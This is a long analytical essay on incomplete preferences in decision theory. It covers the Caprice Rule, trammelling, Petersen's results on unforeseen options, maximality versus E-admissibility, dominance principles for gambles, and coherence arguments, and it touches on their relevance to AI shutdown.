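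Looking at more decisions won't reveal an agent's preference gaps if it always settles them in the same way. Suppose that whenever the woman has no preference between a teaching post and a carpentry job, she takes the carpentry job out of habit. She takes B over A or A+, and B+ over any of the others. She would do so on every menu, including those she never meets, and all these choices fit a ranking with B+ first, then B, A+ and A. On the descriptive reading of a choice function, she is therefore equivalent to a utility maximiser. If a preference is just a disposition to choose reliably, her preferences are complete. Only on the normative reading was she also permitted to choose teaching, and no choice she makes or would make can show that she was.

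Some possible choices by an agent that really does toss coins would show that it is not a utility maximiser. But it may never face the menus where it could make those choices, or it may face each of them only once and happen to choose in a way that fits a ranking. It then differs from a utility maximiser only in things it never does. For someone who cares about an agent because of its effects on the world, as Wentworth does when he thinks about shutdown, that difference matters only if there is some reason to expect the agent to face those menus.

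## Whether following a plan removes the gaps

An agent may face several revealing menus in sequence, and may know that they are coming. It can then treat each menu as a separate problem or all of them as steps in a single plan. Thornley and the commenter first disagreed about which of these to assume. The same actions can reveal a gap under one assumption but not under the other.

### A swap and a return

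Thornley's round trip is a case of this kind. In career terms, the woman leaves the school (A) for the workshop (B), returns to the school at her old salary, and then turns down a better-paid job at the workshop (B+). No complete ranking fits these choices if each is treated as a separate decision, but the commenter replied that a maximiser who ranks A highest could have planned the whole sequence.

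This reply works only if the agent cares about nothing but what it ends up with. If the woman also cares about the year she spent in the workshop, her outcome differs from the one she would have had by staying. A ranking of A, B and B+ then doesn't determine whether the detour was worthwhile.

She must also have foreseen that she could get A back. If her utilities are 2 for A, 1 for B+ and 0 for B, her first swap gives up her best outcome for her worst, which makes sense only if she is certain of getting A back. If there were one chance in a hundred that the school would not take her back, leaving would have an expected utility of 1.98, compared with 2 for staying. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because any utility function that explains her last refusal must put A above B. She need not have foreseen the offer of B+, since she was going to refuse it anyway.

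Finally, the swaps must be free. If each one costs a cent, a maximiser who prefers more money to less would stay put. So would a far-sighted agent with gaps, because it too prefers A to A less two cents, which is what the round trip would leave it with. Charging for swaps therefore doesn't help an observer tell these two agents apart.

A short-sighted agent with gaps in its preferences might pay to swap A for B and then back again. It has no preference between A and B, and a cent isn't enough to create one, so it could accept either swap. But if it followed Thornley's policy of never taking anything worse than an option it had turned down, it would refuse to pay to swap back. An agent that pays to end up where it started has neither looked ahead nor taken account of what it gave up, unless its preferences changed between the swaps.

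When the trades are free, the observer needs to know what the agent expected to tell whether the sequence reveals a gap. No ranking fits her choices if she thought each trade was the last, but if she knew about the return swap, they show only that she was willing to end with A.

### Two choices and one pair

The round trip leaves the agent with a single outcome. In other problems, the agent keeps what it picks each time, and foresight can then change its choices. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen gave the commenter a decision tree of this kind, in which the agent first chooses A or B+, then chooses A+ or B, and keeps both picks.

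Suppose the woman works part-time and fills the two halves of her week separately. For the first half she can teach at the ordinary rate or do carpentry at the better rate. For the second half she can teach at the better rate or do carpentry at the ordinary rate. She doesn't care which job comes first.

If she treated these as unrelated problems, she could take A in the first and B in the second, because she has no preference in either. No ranking would then explain her choices. To explain them, a ranking would have to place A at least as high as B+, and B at least as high as A+. Since B+ is above B and A+ is above A, A would have to be above itself.

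If she looks at the week as a whole, Petersen's rule excludes the pair A and B from the start. That pair would give her one teaching job and one carpentry job, both at the ordinary rate. Choosing the other option each time would give her one of each at the better rate, which she strictly prefers.

The other three pairs remain, and she has no preference between any two of them. Each is the best available pair under some completion of her preferences. In the table, a pair's value is the sum of the values of its two jobs, and the numbers are illustrative.

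| Pair | u(A) | u(A+) | u(B) | u(B+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B+ and A+ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B+ and B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first row, for example, A and A+ together are worth 5, B+ and A+ are worth 4, A and B are worth 2, and B+ and B are worth 1. An observer who sees her fill her week once can always find a row that fits what she did.

No single set of values makes all three pairs best. If A with A+ and B+ with A+ are both best, A and B+ must have the same value. If B+ with A+ and B+ with B are both best, A+ and B must have the same value. But B+ has a higher value than B, and A+ has a higher value than A, so A would need a higher value than itself.

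This argument assumes, as Petersen's example does, that the value of one half of the week doesn't depend on what she does with the other half. Without that assumption, an observer could assign utilities to whole pairs, giving 1 to each of the three permitted pairs and 0 to A with B. Maximizing that function allows exactly the pairs she permits. The same method works in any single tree without chance events, because the observer can give all the maximal outcomes the same utility and the others less.

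The tie doesn't hold in a second tree, where she can have either A+ for both halves of the week or B+ and B. The function already ranks A and A+ equal to B+ and B, and it must rank two halves of A+ above A and A+. It therefore implies that she will always teach. But she has no preference here either, and may take the carpentry jobs. This is the small-improvement test applied to pairs. Foresight has removed the telltale combination from every run in Petersen's tree, but it hasn't given her the same permitted set as someone with a complete ranking of jobs. To detect this, an observer needs more than one run, and either a second tree or the assumption that the two halves of the week don't affect each other.

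### A contract between the pizza-sharers

The woman in Petersen's tree keeps her gaps and plans around them. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent would do better to get rid of them. Its example is again John and David with their veto rule, but now they receive a series of random offers to replace their pizza. Both rank plain cheese worst, with a utility of 0, and sausage best, with a utility of 4. John still vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni.

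John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John promises to allow trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises to allow trades from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then acts on a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the two concessions together can leave them better off.

Whether both men would sign an agreement to give up their vetoes depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that in a hundred evenings they expect twenty offers of anchovy for mushroom and sixty offers of pepperoni for anchovy, with at most one offer an evening. David gains 2 and John loses 1 from each swap of the first kind, while John gains 2 and David loses 1 from each swap of the second. Without vetoes, John gains 100 overall, but David gains 40 and loses 60, a net loss of 20, so he would not sign.

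Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. When the pair sign it, a random draw gives David a one-third chance of giving up his veto. They then expect to turn mushroom into anchovy twenty times and anchovy into pepperoni twenty times. On average, they eat anchovy as often as before but have pepperoni instead of mushroom twenty times, and each man expects to gain 20.

The general argument has the same form. It starts with a contract that drops both vetoes for certain. If this makes anchovy more common than it was, a revised contract drops John's veto with a lower probability; if it makes anchovy rarer, the revised contract drops David's with a lower probability. The frequency of anchovy changes continuously with these probabilities, so at some point it returns to its old level, and the contract's only effect is a shift from mushroom to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude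 that preferences with a trio like A, A+ and B are unstable, and that an agent who can make commitments will keep changing its preferences until a utility function fits them.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the sharers think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that the foresight might come instead from a designer, evolution or a training process. They also acknowledge that John and David must agree on how likely the offers are, and that both kinds of offer must have some chance of arriving. One commenter added that the trades must be reversible and must come up more than once, which is not the case when one of the outcomes is somebody's death.

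#### Thornley's replies

Thornley accepted that the veto rule loses out in this way, but his Caprice Rule avoids the problem. If an agent following the Caprice Rule knows that anchovy leads to pepperoni, it never keeps mushroom, so a contract cannot shift any probability from mushroom to pepperoni.

An agent that doesn't know about the later offer may well keep mushroom, but it also doesn't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won. On his account, the argument shows only that a far-sighted designer might want to fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences.

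Even the designer may not gain by doing so. Thornley describes two trees that the designer thinks equally likely. Both start with a choice between A and B. In one of them, taking B leads to an offer of A+. In the other, taking A leads to an offer of B+. The agent takes A with probability p and doesn't see what comes next. It misses an improvement if it takes A in the first tree or B in the second, which happens with probability

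p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2.

The agent is just as likely to miss out whatever the value of p, even if a designer commits it to always taking A or always taking B.

If the first tree has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, the chance of missing out is 0.4 + 0.2p. Always taking B lowers this chance to 0.4, compared with 0.5 for an agent that tosses a fair coin. But an agent that always takes B never ends with A or B+, so the commitment also shifts probability between outcomes the agent doesn't rank. The pizza contract was designed to avoid this shift.

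Thornley's example considers only commitments about the first choice, but the designer could also gain from one about the second. In the equally likely trees above, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every choice has probability 3/8 of ending with each of A and B, and 1/8 of ending with each of A+ and B+. If the designer commits it to accept every second offer, all four outcomes have probability 1/4. This moves probability 1/8 from A to A+ and 1/8 from B to B+, which is better on every completion. The agent now acts as if it ranked A and B equally, and ranked A+ and B+ above both.

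So a designer who is stuck with a short-sighted agent can have a reason to fill in some of its gaps, even in Thornley's own case. This helps Wentworth and Lorell less than it may seem, because an agent that applied the Caprice Rule to whole plans, and knew that both trees were possible, would not need the designer's help to rule out tossing a coin at the second choice.

Short-sighted agents with complete preferences can also gain from commitments. Suppose two people prefer sausage pizza to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, and vegetarians are going round offering sausage for mushroom. If the two only accept trades for a pizza they prefer, they will refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom, although they could soon trade the mushroom for sausage. They would do better to commit to accepting the swap, even if their preferences have no gaps. Thornley thinks we learn more from the pizza argument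 about the value of commitments to agents that don't look ahead than about incomplete preferences.

Wentworth also noticed that in each of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them in. Thornley agreed that this was a problem and said he was still looking for a way round it. If an agent turns a gap between A and B into a preference for A, it will choose A from then on, and it does not now object to that choice. Thornley's replies remove the pressure on a far-sighted agent to fill in its gaps, but they give it no reason to protect them.

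### Trammelling

Another commenter suspected that the Caprice Rule would fill in the gaps by itself. Each time the agent decides between two outcomes it hasn't ranked, it seems to acquire a preference between them, and over time these preferences would add up to a ranking. Thornley replied that this would take a very wide range of choices, and the agent might never face enough of them.

*Trammelling* occurs when repeated choice shrinks the set of permitted options. If it went far enough, an agent that began with gaps in its preferences would end up behaving like one with complete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this the Trammelling Concern.

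Petersen first considers agents that know which tree they face, or at least have beliefs about it that cover every possibility. The mule that can't compare hay with water is one of these agents. Once it has set off, we can predict where it will stop, and Petersen sees nothing wrong with that: "We wanted the mule to pick its plan arbitrarily, and it did." We make the prediction by seeing which plan the mule is carrying out, so the mule need not have formed a preference for hay.

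Suppose the mule knows that it will stand between hay and water again tomorrow, and that today's meal won't affect how it compares them. It has four plans for the two days and no preference between any of them. If it eats the hay today, two of these plans are still open, one for each choice tomorrow, so today's choice has not narrowed tomorrow's. Petersen treats any further choice that the agent foresees as part of the same tree, and as one the agent has already taken into account.

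If the part-time worker takes B+ for the first half of the week, she can take either A+ or B for the second. But if she takes A first, she must then take A+, because she has ruled out the pair A with B. Someone who began watching after she took A would see her reliably choose teaching over carpentry, although she has no preference between those two jobs. Petersen explains this by saying that she was choosing between pairs of jobs rather than single jobs, and that a better pair than A with B was available when she started.

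Another participant raised a similar point about the small tree in which swapping A for B leads to an offer of A+. An agent that looks ahead always makes the first swap, so the participant concluded that a later offer can lead an agent to trade across a gap. Petersen answered that the agent may still end with either B or A+. Both are right, because looking ahead can make a single step predictable even when the agent has no preference between the two outcomes being swapped, while leaving more than one final outcome open.

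#### Completion at time zero

Wentworth objected that if the agent picks a plan at time zero and acts from then on as though its preferences were complete, the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". The objection holds even if nobody can tell beforehand which plan the agent will pick. If an agent's preferences became complete over several years, we would call that trammelling even if we couldn't have predicted which ranking it would settle on.

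Petersen replied that picking a plan doesn't shrink the set of permitted plans. The agent doesn't mind which of them it follows, both before it picks and when it picks. If it faced the same options again, it might pick a different one. So it would be a mistake to describe it as having complete preferences at the moment of choice.

Wentworth describes what the agent does once it has a plan, while Petersen describes what it would accept before it has one. Wentworth's description is accurate for an agent that settles its whole plan at the start and never reconsiders. Someone who knew the plan could predict every step, and a complete ranking would give the same predictions.

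But Petersen's rule also works for an agent that looks ahead again at every choice point instead of settling everything at the start. Petersen proves that when an agent knows its decision tree, a plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable for as long as the agent can still follow it, and any continuation that is acceptable later was also acceptable at the start. So the woman who took B+ for the first half of her week may not yet have decided about the second. An observer can't tell from what she has done so far what she will choose, and she did not fix complete preferences at the start. Her preferences only look fixed after she has filled her week and someone has found values that fit her choices.

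This part of Petersen's case is a conceptual argument without a theorem of its own, and he says readers should judge it accordingly. It also doesn't cover an agent that comes across options it had never thought of. The agent could not have included those options in a plan, so we can't say they were permitted or ruled out from the start.

### Options that the agent did not foresee

An agent is unaware of an option if it assigns no probability to the option turning up. It believes that a branch of its decision tree ends at some outcome, goes there, and finds another choice to make. Petersen proves several results about such agents, all for trees without chance events.

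Proposition 7 covers the case in which the tree grows but no new outcomes appear. The agent can then still choose arbitrarily between the same outcomes as before. Suppose the woman chooses between teaching at the higher salary (A+) and ordinary carpentry (B), believing that the choice is final. She takes the carpentry job, then discovers that the school would still hire her on the same terms. She may switch or stay. This follows from Set Contraction, because every outcome available now was available before.

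Things can change when the new choice brings a new outcome. Say the woman gave up teaching at her old salary (A) for carpentry (B), and the school unexpectedly offers to take her back on a lower salary (A−). If she had never held A, she could choose either B or A−. But Petersen extends his rule to unforeseen options by adding that the agent must not choose anything worse than what it knew it could have had before. She knew she could have had A, which is better than A−, so under this rule she must keep B.

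Here Petersen accepts that trammelling occurs. The agent's earlier choice has closed a gap, and from now on she will turn down A− as reliably as if she ranked carpentry above it. If she had foreseen the offer, she would also have turned it down, but because the plan of leaving and coming back for less would have been unacceptable from the beginning. When the offer takes her by surprise, her earlier choice rules out a possibility she had never considered.

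By Proposition 8, if preferences are transitive, the agent's choice stays arbitrary whenever it has no preference between any of the available outcomes and there is no outcome it strictly prefers to any of them. An earlier refusal can rule out an outcome only if the agent refused something it strictly prefers to that outcome, so no number of earlier refusals can rule out the outcomes now available.

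Proposition 9 uses this to give a lower bound on the number of outcomes between which the choice must stay arbitrary. It assumes that comparability is also transitive, so if the agent can compare x with y and y with z, it can compare x with z. The outcomes then fall into classes, and the agent can compare two outcomes exactly when they are in the same class. The lower bound is the number of classes.

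The standard example has two classes, one for teaching and one for carpentry, whose best members are A+ and B+. Whatever the woman has turned down before, she can still choose either one when offered those two. This isn't guaranteed for A− and B, as her experience with the school showed.

Petersen takes these results as reassurance that gaps never disappear completely. They do establish that, but they guarantee fairly little. Suppose there are twenty teaching posts and twenty carpentry jobs, each class strictly ranked, and the agent starts with a gap between every post and every job, which makes 400 gaps. Proposition 9 guarantees only that the gap between the best post and the best job will remain. Many of the other 399 may remain too. How many disappear depends on which options the agent comes across and which it has refused. Petersen himself says that the question to ask about any particular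 agent is whether its gaps will disappear in a way that matters.

He left out trees with both chance events and unforeseen options for lack of time, but he suspects that they would not change the main conclusions. He also points out that someone who doubts his argument about known trees can still apply the results to those trees, because any choice that stays arbitrary despite surprises also stays arbitrary when the agent knows the tree.

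The assumption about comparability is harder to accept for the kind of gap that people seem to have. The woman has no preference between teaching and carpentry at roughly their present pay, but she would surely rather teach at ten times her salary than work as a carpenter for ordinary pay. She can compare the better-paid teaching job with both her present post and the carpentry job, but she can't compare those two with each other. Her outcomes therefore don't fall into separate classes, and Proposition 9 does not apply to her. Proposition 8 still does, but it covers only outcomes that nothing beats. If the school could pay ten times as much and she prefers that to everything the workshop could offer, there is only one such outcome, so the proposition covers none of her choices between the two careers.

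## When a choice between gambles cannot be rationalised

In a tree without chance events, an agent that ends with a maximal outcome always passes the single-run test. When the agent chooses between gambles, it can fail the test with a single choice, by picking a maximal option that no suitable utility function makes best.

The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For an agent with gaps in its preferences, we can use a set of utility functions, as the Caprice Rule does. The agent prefers one gamble to another if every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility.

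### A job agency

Suppose the woman in the career example can teach (A), work as a carpenter (B), or sign up with an agency that places people at random (C). The agency gives her the teaching post with probability 0.4, the carpentry job with probability 0.4 and no job (D) with probability 0.2. She would rather have either job than none. Two utility functions, with illustrative numbers, describe her preferences.

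| Option | Pro-teaching function | Pro-carpentry function |
|---|---|---|
| A, teaching | 10 | 1 |
| B, carpentry | 1 | 10 |
| D, no job | 0 | 0 |
| C, the agency | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Under the pro-teaching function, the agency is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.4, and the other function gives the same total. Teaching is worth more than the agency under one function and less under the other, and the same is true of carpentry. She therefore doesn't strictly prefer either job to the agency, so the agency (C) is maximal among A, B and C, and a rule that permits every maximal option lets her sign up.

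No expected-utility maximiser who ranks D below both jobs would choose the agency. Its expected utility is a weighted average of u(A), u(B) and u(D), where u is the maximiser's utility function. If u(A) is at least as high as u(B), the average is below u(A) because u(D) is lower than u(A), so teaching is better. If u(B) is higher than u(A), carpentry is better for the same reason.

Any chance of D, however small, is enough for this argument, but the agency stays maximal even when that chance is large. If D has probability d and the two jobs share the rest equally, the agency is worth 5.5(1 − d) on both functions. This is more than 1 as long as d is below 9/11, so she could accept an 80 per cent chance of unemployment and her choice would still be no worse than either job by her own preferences.

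The observer has to know what odds she believed the agency offered, and that she ranks D below both jobs. Even then, the choice doesn't prove that her preferences have gaps. Another agent might rank every gamble by the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it. Teaching and carpentry would each score 1 and the agency 4.4, so this agent would sign up too, although its ranking has no gaps. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares this rule, called Γ-maximin, with maximality and four others, for agents who are unsure of probabilities rather than utilities. Choosing C therefore shows only that an agent does not maximise expected utility, not that its preferences are incomplete.

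### Tossing a coin instead

The woman could also choose between teaching and carpentry by tossing a fair coin. The toss has an expected utility of 5.5 on both utility functions, so she prefers it to the agency (C). C is no longer maximal when the toss is available.

The Caprice Rule excludes the agency only if tossing a coin counts as one of the available sequences. It would be odd to assume that the agent cannot randomise, since the rule already lets it choose at random. But if the agent compares only A, B and C and then picks one at random, it may still end up with the agency.

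The example is a case of a general result. If the agent can randomise freely between its plans, and the set of utility functions is convex and compact, then every maximal plan is optimal for some function in the set. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. For functions over finitely many outcomes, a set is compact if all the functions' values lie within a fixed range and the set contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members.

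The proof is easiest to see when the set consists of two functions and their averages. We can plot each plan as a point, with its expected utility on one function as the horizontal coordinate and on the other as the vertical. Because the agent can randomise, the available plans fill a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a plan x is maximal, the quadrant above and to the right of it contains no available plan. This quadrant is also convex, so we can draw a straight line through x with the region on one side and the quadrant on the other.

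This line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant. It therefore gives two nonnegative weights for which no available plan has a higher weighted average of the two expected utilities than x. A plan's weighted average is its expected utility under the function obtained by averaging the two utility functions with the same weights. That function is in the set because the set is convex, so x is optimal for a function in the set.

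With more functions, let g(y, u) be the agent's gain in expected utility, under the function u, from switching from x to another plan y. Since x is maximal, no plan has a positive gain under every function, so for each y there is some u with g(y, u) ≤ 0. This u may be different for each y. But the gain from a mixture of plans is the average of their gains, and the gain under an average of functions is the average of the gains under each, so the minimax theorem applies. Suppose one player picks y to make the gain large and another picks u to make it small. The second player can keep the gain at zero or below by choosing u after seeing y. According to the theorem, that player can do just as well by choosing u first. Some single function u* therefore gives g(y, u*) ≤ 0 for every available y, so x is optimal for u*.

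If x involves a coin toss, every plan that the coin could select is also optimal for u*, because an average of expected utilities can equal the maximum only if each of them does. In the career example, the average of the two functions gives both jobs 5.5 and the agency 4.4, so it explains her choice whichever way the coin lands. An agent that meets these conditions therefore satisfies single-plan equivalence even when there are chance events. The commenter who proposed the single-run test had described the Caprice Rule as randomising among maximal plans. Such randomising guarantees a rationalisation here only if those plans are still maximal when randomised plans are also options.

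### Levi's rule and the conditions

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits an option only if it is *E-admissible*, meaning that at least one utility function in the set gives it the highest expected utility. In the menu of A, B and C, both jobs are E-admissible and the agency is not. An agent that follows this rule passes the test in any single choice, with or without a coin, as long as every function in the set respects the agent's strict preferences. Caspar Hare's *prospectism*, which Bales and colleagues discuss and reject, has the same form. It permits an action exactly when some coherent completion of the agent's preferences gives that action the highest expected utility.

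Much of this literature is about agents with one utility function and a set of probabilities. For such agents, Peter Walley showed in 1991 that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options when the options form a convex set and the set of probabilities is convex and closed (a closed set includes its boundary). Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, notes that the geometrical arguments used for sets of probabilities also work for a set of utility functions with fixed probabilities.

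Even when the set of options is convex, comparing options in pairs may fail to pick out the E-admissible ones if the set of probabilities is convex but not closed, as Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

The same gap in the conditions affects the standard example. The set of all utility functions that respect the woman's strict preferences is convex but not closed. It contains functions on which the higher teaching salary adds 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, but not their limit, on which it adds nothing. The result still holds for this set if the agent has finitely many plans to mix and one plan can count as better than another even if they tie on some of the functions, as in the Caprice Rule. A stronger separation theorem then shows that if no function in the set makes a plan optimal, some mixture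 of available plans is better than it in this sense.

It also matters whether the set of functions is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. Suppose the woman could also teach carpentry at a college, which is worth 6 on both of her functions. No lottery between A and B is worth at least 6 on both, so the college job is maximal even if she can randomise between A and B. It is not best on either function, because teaching scores 10 on one and carpentry scores 10 on the other. But it is best on their average, where A and B are worth 5.5 each.

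Adding the average to her set would not change which gambles she prefers, because whenever both functions rank X above Y, so does their average. But it would change which gambles Levi's rule permits her to choose, so choices made by this rule can reveal more about the set than her preferences between pairs of gambles can. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, find that such choices distinguish between any two sets of probabilities. This makes little difference to the single-run test, because the observer may use any function that respects her known preferences, and the average does.

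The result would be harder to apply if the observer didn't know the agent's world model, because averaging two pairs of a probability distribution and a utility function usually doesn't give another such pair. Nau gets a convex set by allowing utility functions that can value the same outcome differently in different states of the world. The single-run test avoids this problem by holding the world model fixed. The result also assumes that the agent uses all the probabilities in that model. Some proposed rules for AI don't meet this assumption, because they ignore the probability of shutdown.

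### The dispute over dominance

Thornley and the commenter disagreed about how preferences between outcomes constrain preferences between gambles. Their example was again a choice between keeping A and taking the gamble of swapping it for B, with an even chance of being offered A+ later.

The commenter thought that an agent with a gap between A and B should never choose A over the gamble. If it accepts the gamble and takes A+ whenever it can, half the time it gets A+, which is better than A, and otherwise it gets B, which is not worse than A. In the commenter's view, choices on the way to an outcome should follow from preferences over outcomes. If the agent could form a new preference between A and the gamble, its preferences over outcomes would not limit those choices.

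Thornley replied by distinguishing two relations between gambles. One gamble *statewise dominates* another if its outcome is at least as preferred in every state of the world and strictly preferred in some state. It *statewise pseudodominates* the other if its outcome in every state is either at least as preferred or separated from the other outcome by a gap, and is strictly preferred in some state. An even chance of A+ or B pseudodominates A. It doesn't dominate A, because the agent does not rank A and B.

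He thinks capable agents will plausibly prefer a gamble to any other that it statewise dominates. He doesn't think the same about gambles that it pseudodominates, because preferring it to those would make the agents' preferences circular. An example uses four gambles on a coin, where A− and B− are slightly worse versions of A and B.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
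| B− or A+ | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| A− or B+ | A− | B+ |

Each gamble pseudodominates the one below it. For example, B is better than B− on heads, and on tails the agent has no preference between B and A+. But the bottom gamble also pseudodominates the top one, since B+ is better than B and the agent has no preference between A− and B, so the gambles form a cycle. The commenter suspected that Thornley had matched up the states differently for each comparison, but the table matches them the same way throughout and the cycle still occurs.

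Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a similar circle that needs only A, A+ and B. There are three equally likely states. Across these states, the first gamble gives A+, B and A, the second gives A, A+ and B, and the third gives B, A and A+. Each gamble pseudodominates the next, and the third pseudodominates the first. But all three give a one-in-three chance of each outcome, so every expected-utility function values them equally.

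Bales and colleagues describe a choice between A+ for certain and a gamble that gives A in one state and B in another. The Caprice Rule permits the gamble if the agent's set of utility functions includes one that ranks B far above A+, and B is likely enough for a maximiser of that function to take it. Bales and colleagues have the natural intuition that the agent must take A+, because it is never worse and is sometimes better.

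Whoever is right about the agent with gaps, seeing it choose A would not show that it has any. If A+, A and B have utilities 1.1, 1 and 0, the gamble is worth at most 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.55, while A is worth 1. These utilities are consistent with the agent's preference for A+ over A, so they rationalise its choice. A principle against pseudodominated choices would therefore forbid the agent a choice that a utility maximiser with the same strict preference could sensibly make.

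### A dollar in the right-hand box

A different state-by-state principle would let the agent make a choice that no suitable utility function explains. Bales and colleagues take their example from Hare. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets A and which gets B, then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. Let A+ and B+ be A and B with the dollar added. You can take either box, but you can't look inside first.

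However the coin landed, you have no preference between the contents of the two boxes, because you are choosing either between B and A+ or between A and B+. Bales and colleagues conclude that you may take the left-hand box. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an action if its outcome in every state is no worse than the outcomes of the alternatives.

No utility function that ranks A+ above A and B+ above B can explain taking the left-hand box, because the right-hand box is worth ½u(A+) + ½u(B+), which is always more than the left-hand box's ½u(A) + ½u(B). A set of such functions therefore also rules out the left-hand box, and the agent doesn't need to toss a coin of its own to do better, since it can just take the right-hand box. Competitiveness conflicts with the way the Caprice Rule compares gambles.

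Francis and Gustafsson argue that you should take the right-hand box. They defend *stochastic dominance*, which requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you like better, whichever states those outcomes fall in. Their argument starts with an apple, an orange and some poison. Since you prefer the apple to the poison, it seems you shouldn't care whether a fair coin gives you the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round. The same seems true of the orange and the poison.

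They then extend this to the apple and the orange, which you may not be able to rank. Suppose a gamble gives you the apple, the orange and the poison in three equally likely states, in that order. You swap the apple with the poison, then the poison with the orange, and finally the poison with the apple. Each swap is between the poison and a fruit, so it makes no difference to you. The poison is back in the third state, but the apple and the orange have changed places. If you may ignore a state in which both gambles give the same outcome, then you don't care which fruit comes with which side of a coin.

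In the boxes example, you can swap A and B in the left-hand box without making it better or worse. The right-hand box then holds the same item as the left-hand one in each state, plus a dollar, so by transitivity you must prefer the right-hand box. The argument depends on its assumptions about swaps and shared outcomes, but these look harder to give up than Competitiveness, because rejecting them would also affect choices between outcomes that you can rank.

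Taking the left-hand box conflicts with utility maximisation only when the odds are nearly even. Bales and colleagues consider a version in which the right-hand box gets A if a die lands on six, and B otherwise. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 1 and the dollar adds 0.1. The left-hand box is then worth 8.5 and the right-hand box only 2.6, so a utility maximiser could take the left one. Bales and colleagues count it as a point against prospectism that changing the odds in this way changes which choices the theory permits. The agency, in contrast, fails the test whatever the odds of the two jobs, as long as there is some chance of unemployment.

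### Apples and oranges

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes another limit on preferences between gambles. Under *Negative Dominance*, an agent may prefer gamble X to gamble Y only if it prefers some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. This allows a preference for the right-hand box, because A+ is better than A. It also allows the woman to prefer a coin toss between the two jobs over the agency, because either job is better than none.

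In Lederman's example, a consumer can keep what she has or accept a gamble with two equally likely results. In one she gains four apples and loses two oranges, and in the other she gains four oranges and loses two apples. She doesn't rank either result against what she has now, so by Negative Dominance she can't prefer the gamble. But on average the gamble gives her one more apple and one more orange, which she would certainly like to have.

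Lederman shows that the conflict arises even if she only averages over one kind of fruit at a time. Suppose she is indifferent between no change and an even chance of gaining or losing four apples, and likewise for oranges. Suppose she also satisfies *Independence*, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change her preference between them. Then she is also indifferent between no change and a gamble with four equally likely results: gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges or losing four oranges.

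Suppose we improve this gamble by adding four oranges to the result in which she loses apples and four apples to the result in which she loses oranges. She must prefer the improved gamble to no change. Two of its results leave her with four extra oranges and, on average, two fewer apples. The other two leave her with four extra apples and, on average, two fewer oranges. Replacing each pair by its average gives the gamble she started with, so she must prefer that gamble to no change, which violates Negative Dominance.

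Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, gives up Independence, and proves that such a theory can be consistent and respect stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days' holiday to a gamble with equal chances of a job paying $100,000 with 55 days and one paying $200,000 with 5 days. On average, the gamble offers $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holiday at constant rates would presumably prefer the certain job to the gamble, even if she didn't prefer it to either of the two jobs in the gamble.

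Suppose Lederman's consumer turns down the gamble on fruit. If the observer knows only how she ranks outcomes, a utility function that assigns 1 to her current holdings and 0 to both results of the gamble explains her choice. Lederman shows that a set of utility functions can satisfy Negative Dominance if it includes every function that never assigns less to a bundle with at least as much of both fruits. But suppose the observer also knows that she values each extra apple at a constant amount a and each extra orange at a constant amount b, both positive. The gamble is then worth a + b more than keeping what she has, so no such utility function explains her refusal.

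## What may count as an outcome

So far the outcomes have been fixed as jobs, pairs of jobs or bundles of fruit, and the observer has only chosen which numbers to give them. An observer who can also choose how to describe the outcomes has much more freedom. If an outcome can include everything the agent did along the way, then for any behaviour there is some utility function that fits it.

### A taxi ride in a circle

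Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. If each ride costs $10 and she starts in San Jose with $100, then after three rides she is back in San Jose with $70, though she knew from the start that she could have stayed there.

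If the outcome is only the city she ends up in and the money she has left, no utility function that increases with money can rationalise the trip, because San Jose with $100 has a higher utility than San Jose with $70. If the outcome also includes her whole route, such a function can. For example, it could assign 1 to the loop she took and 0 to every other route, then add 0.01 for each dollar she has left. The loop is then optimal, with a utility of 1.70 compared with 1.00 for staying at home, and for any given route, having more money left still gives a higher utility.

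The function isn't strange, since people go on sightseeing trips. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021), an AI Impacts essay, gives the example of air passengers, who often pay to end up where they began and wouldn't worry about being told they had been money-pumped.

Arbital describes the kind of theorem one might hope to prove: if we can't view an agent's behaviour as coherent with any consistent preference ordering, the agent must be following a dominated strategy. If the ordering may be over whole histories, we can always view the behaviour as coherent, so the theorem would be true only because no agent would meet its condition.

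### Shah's argument

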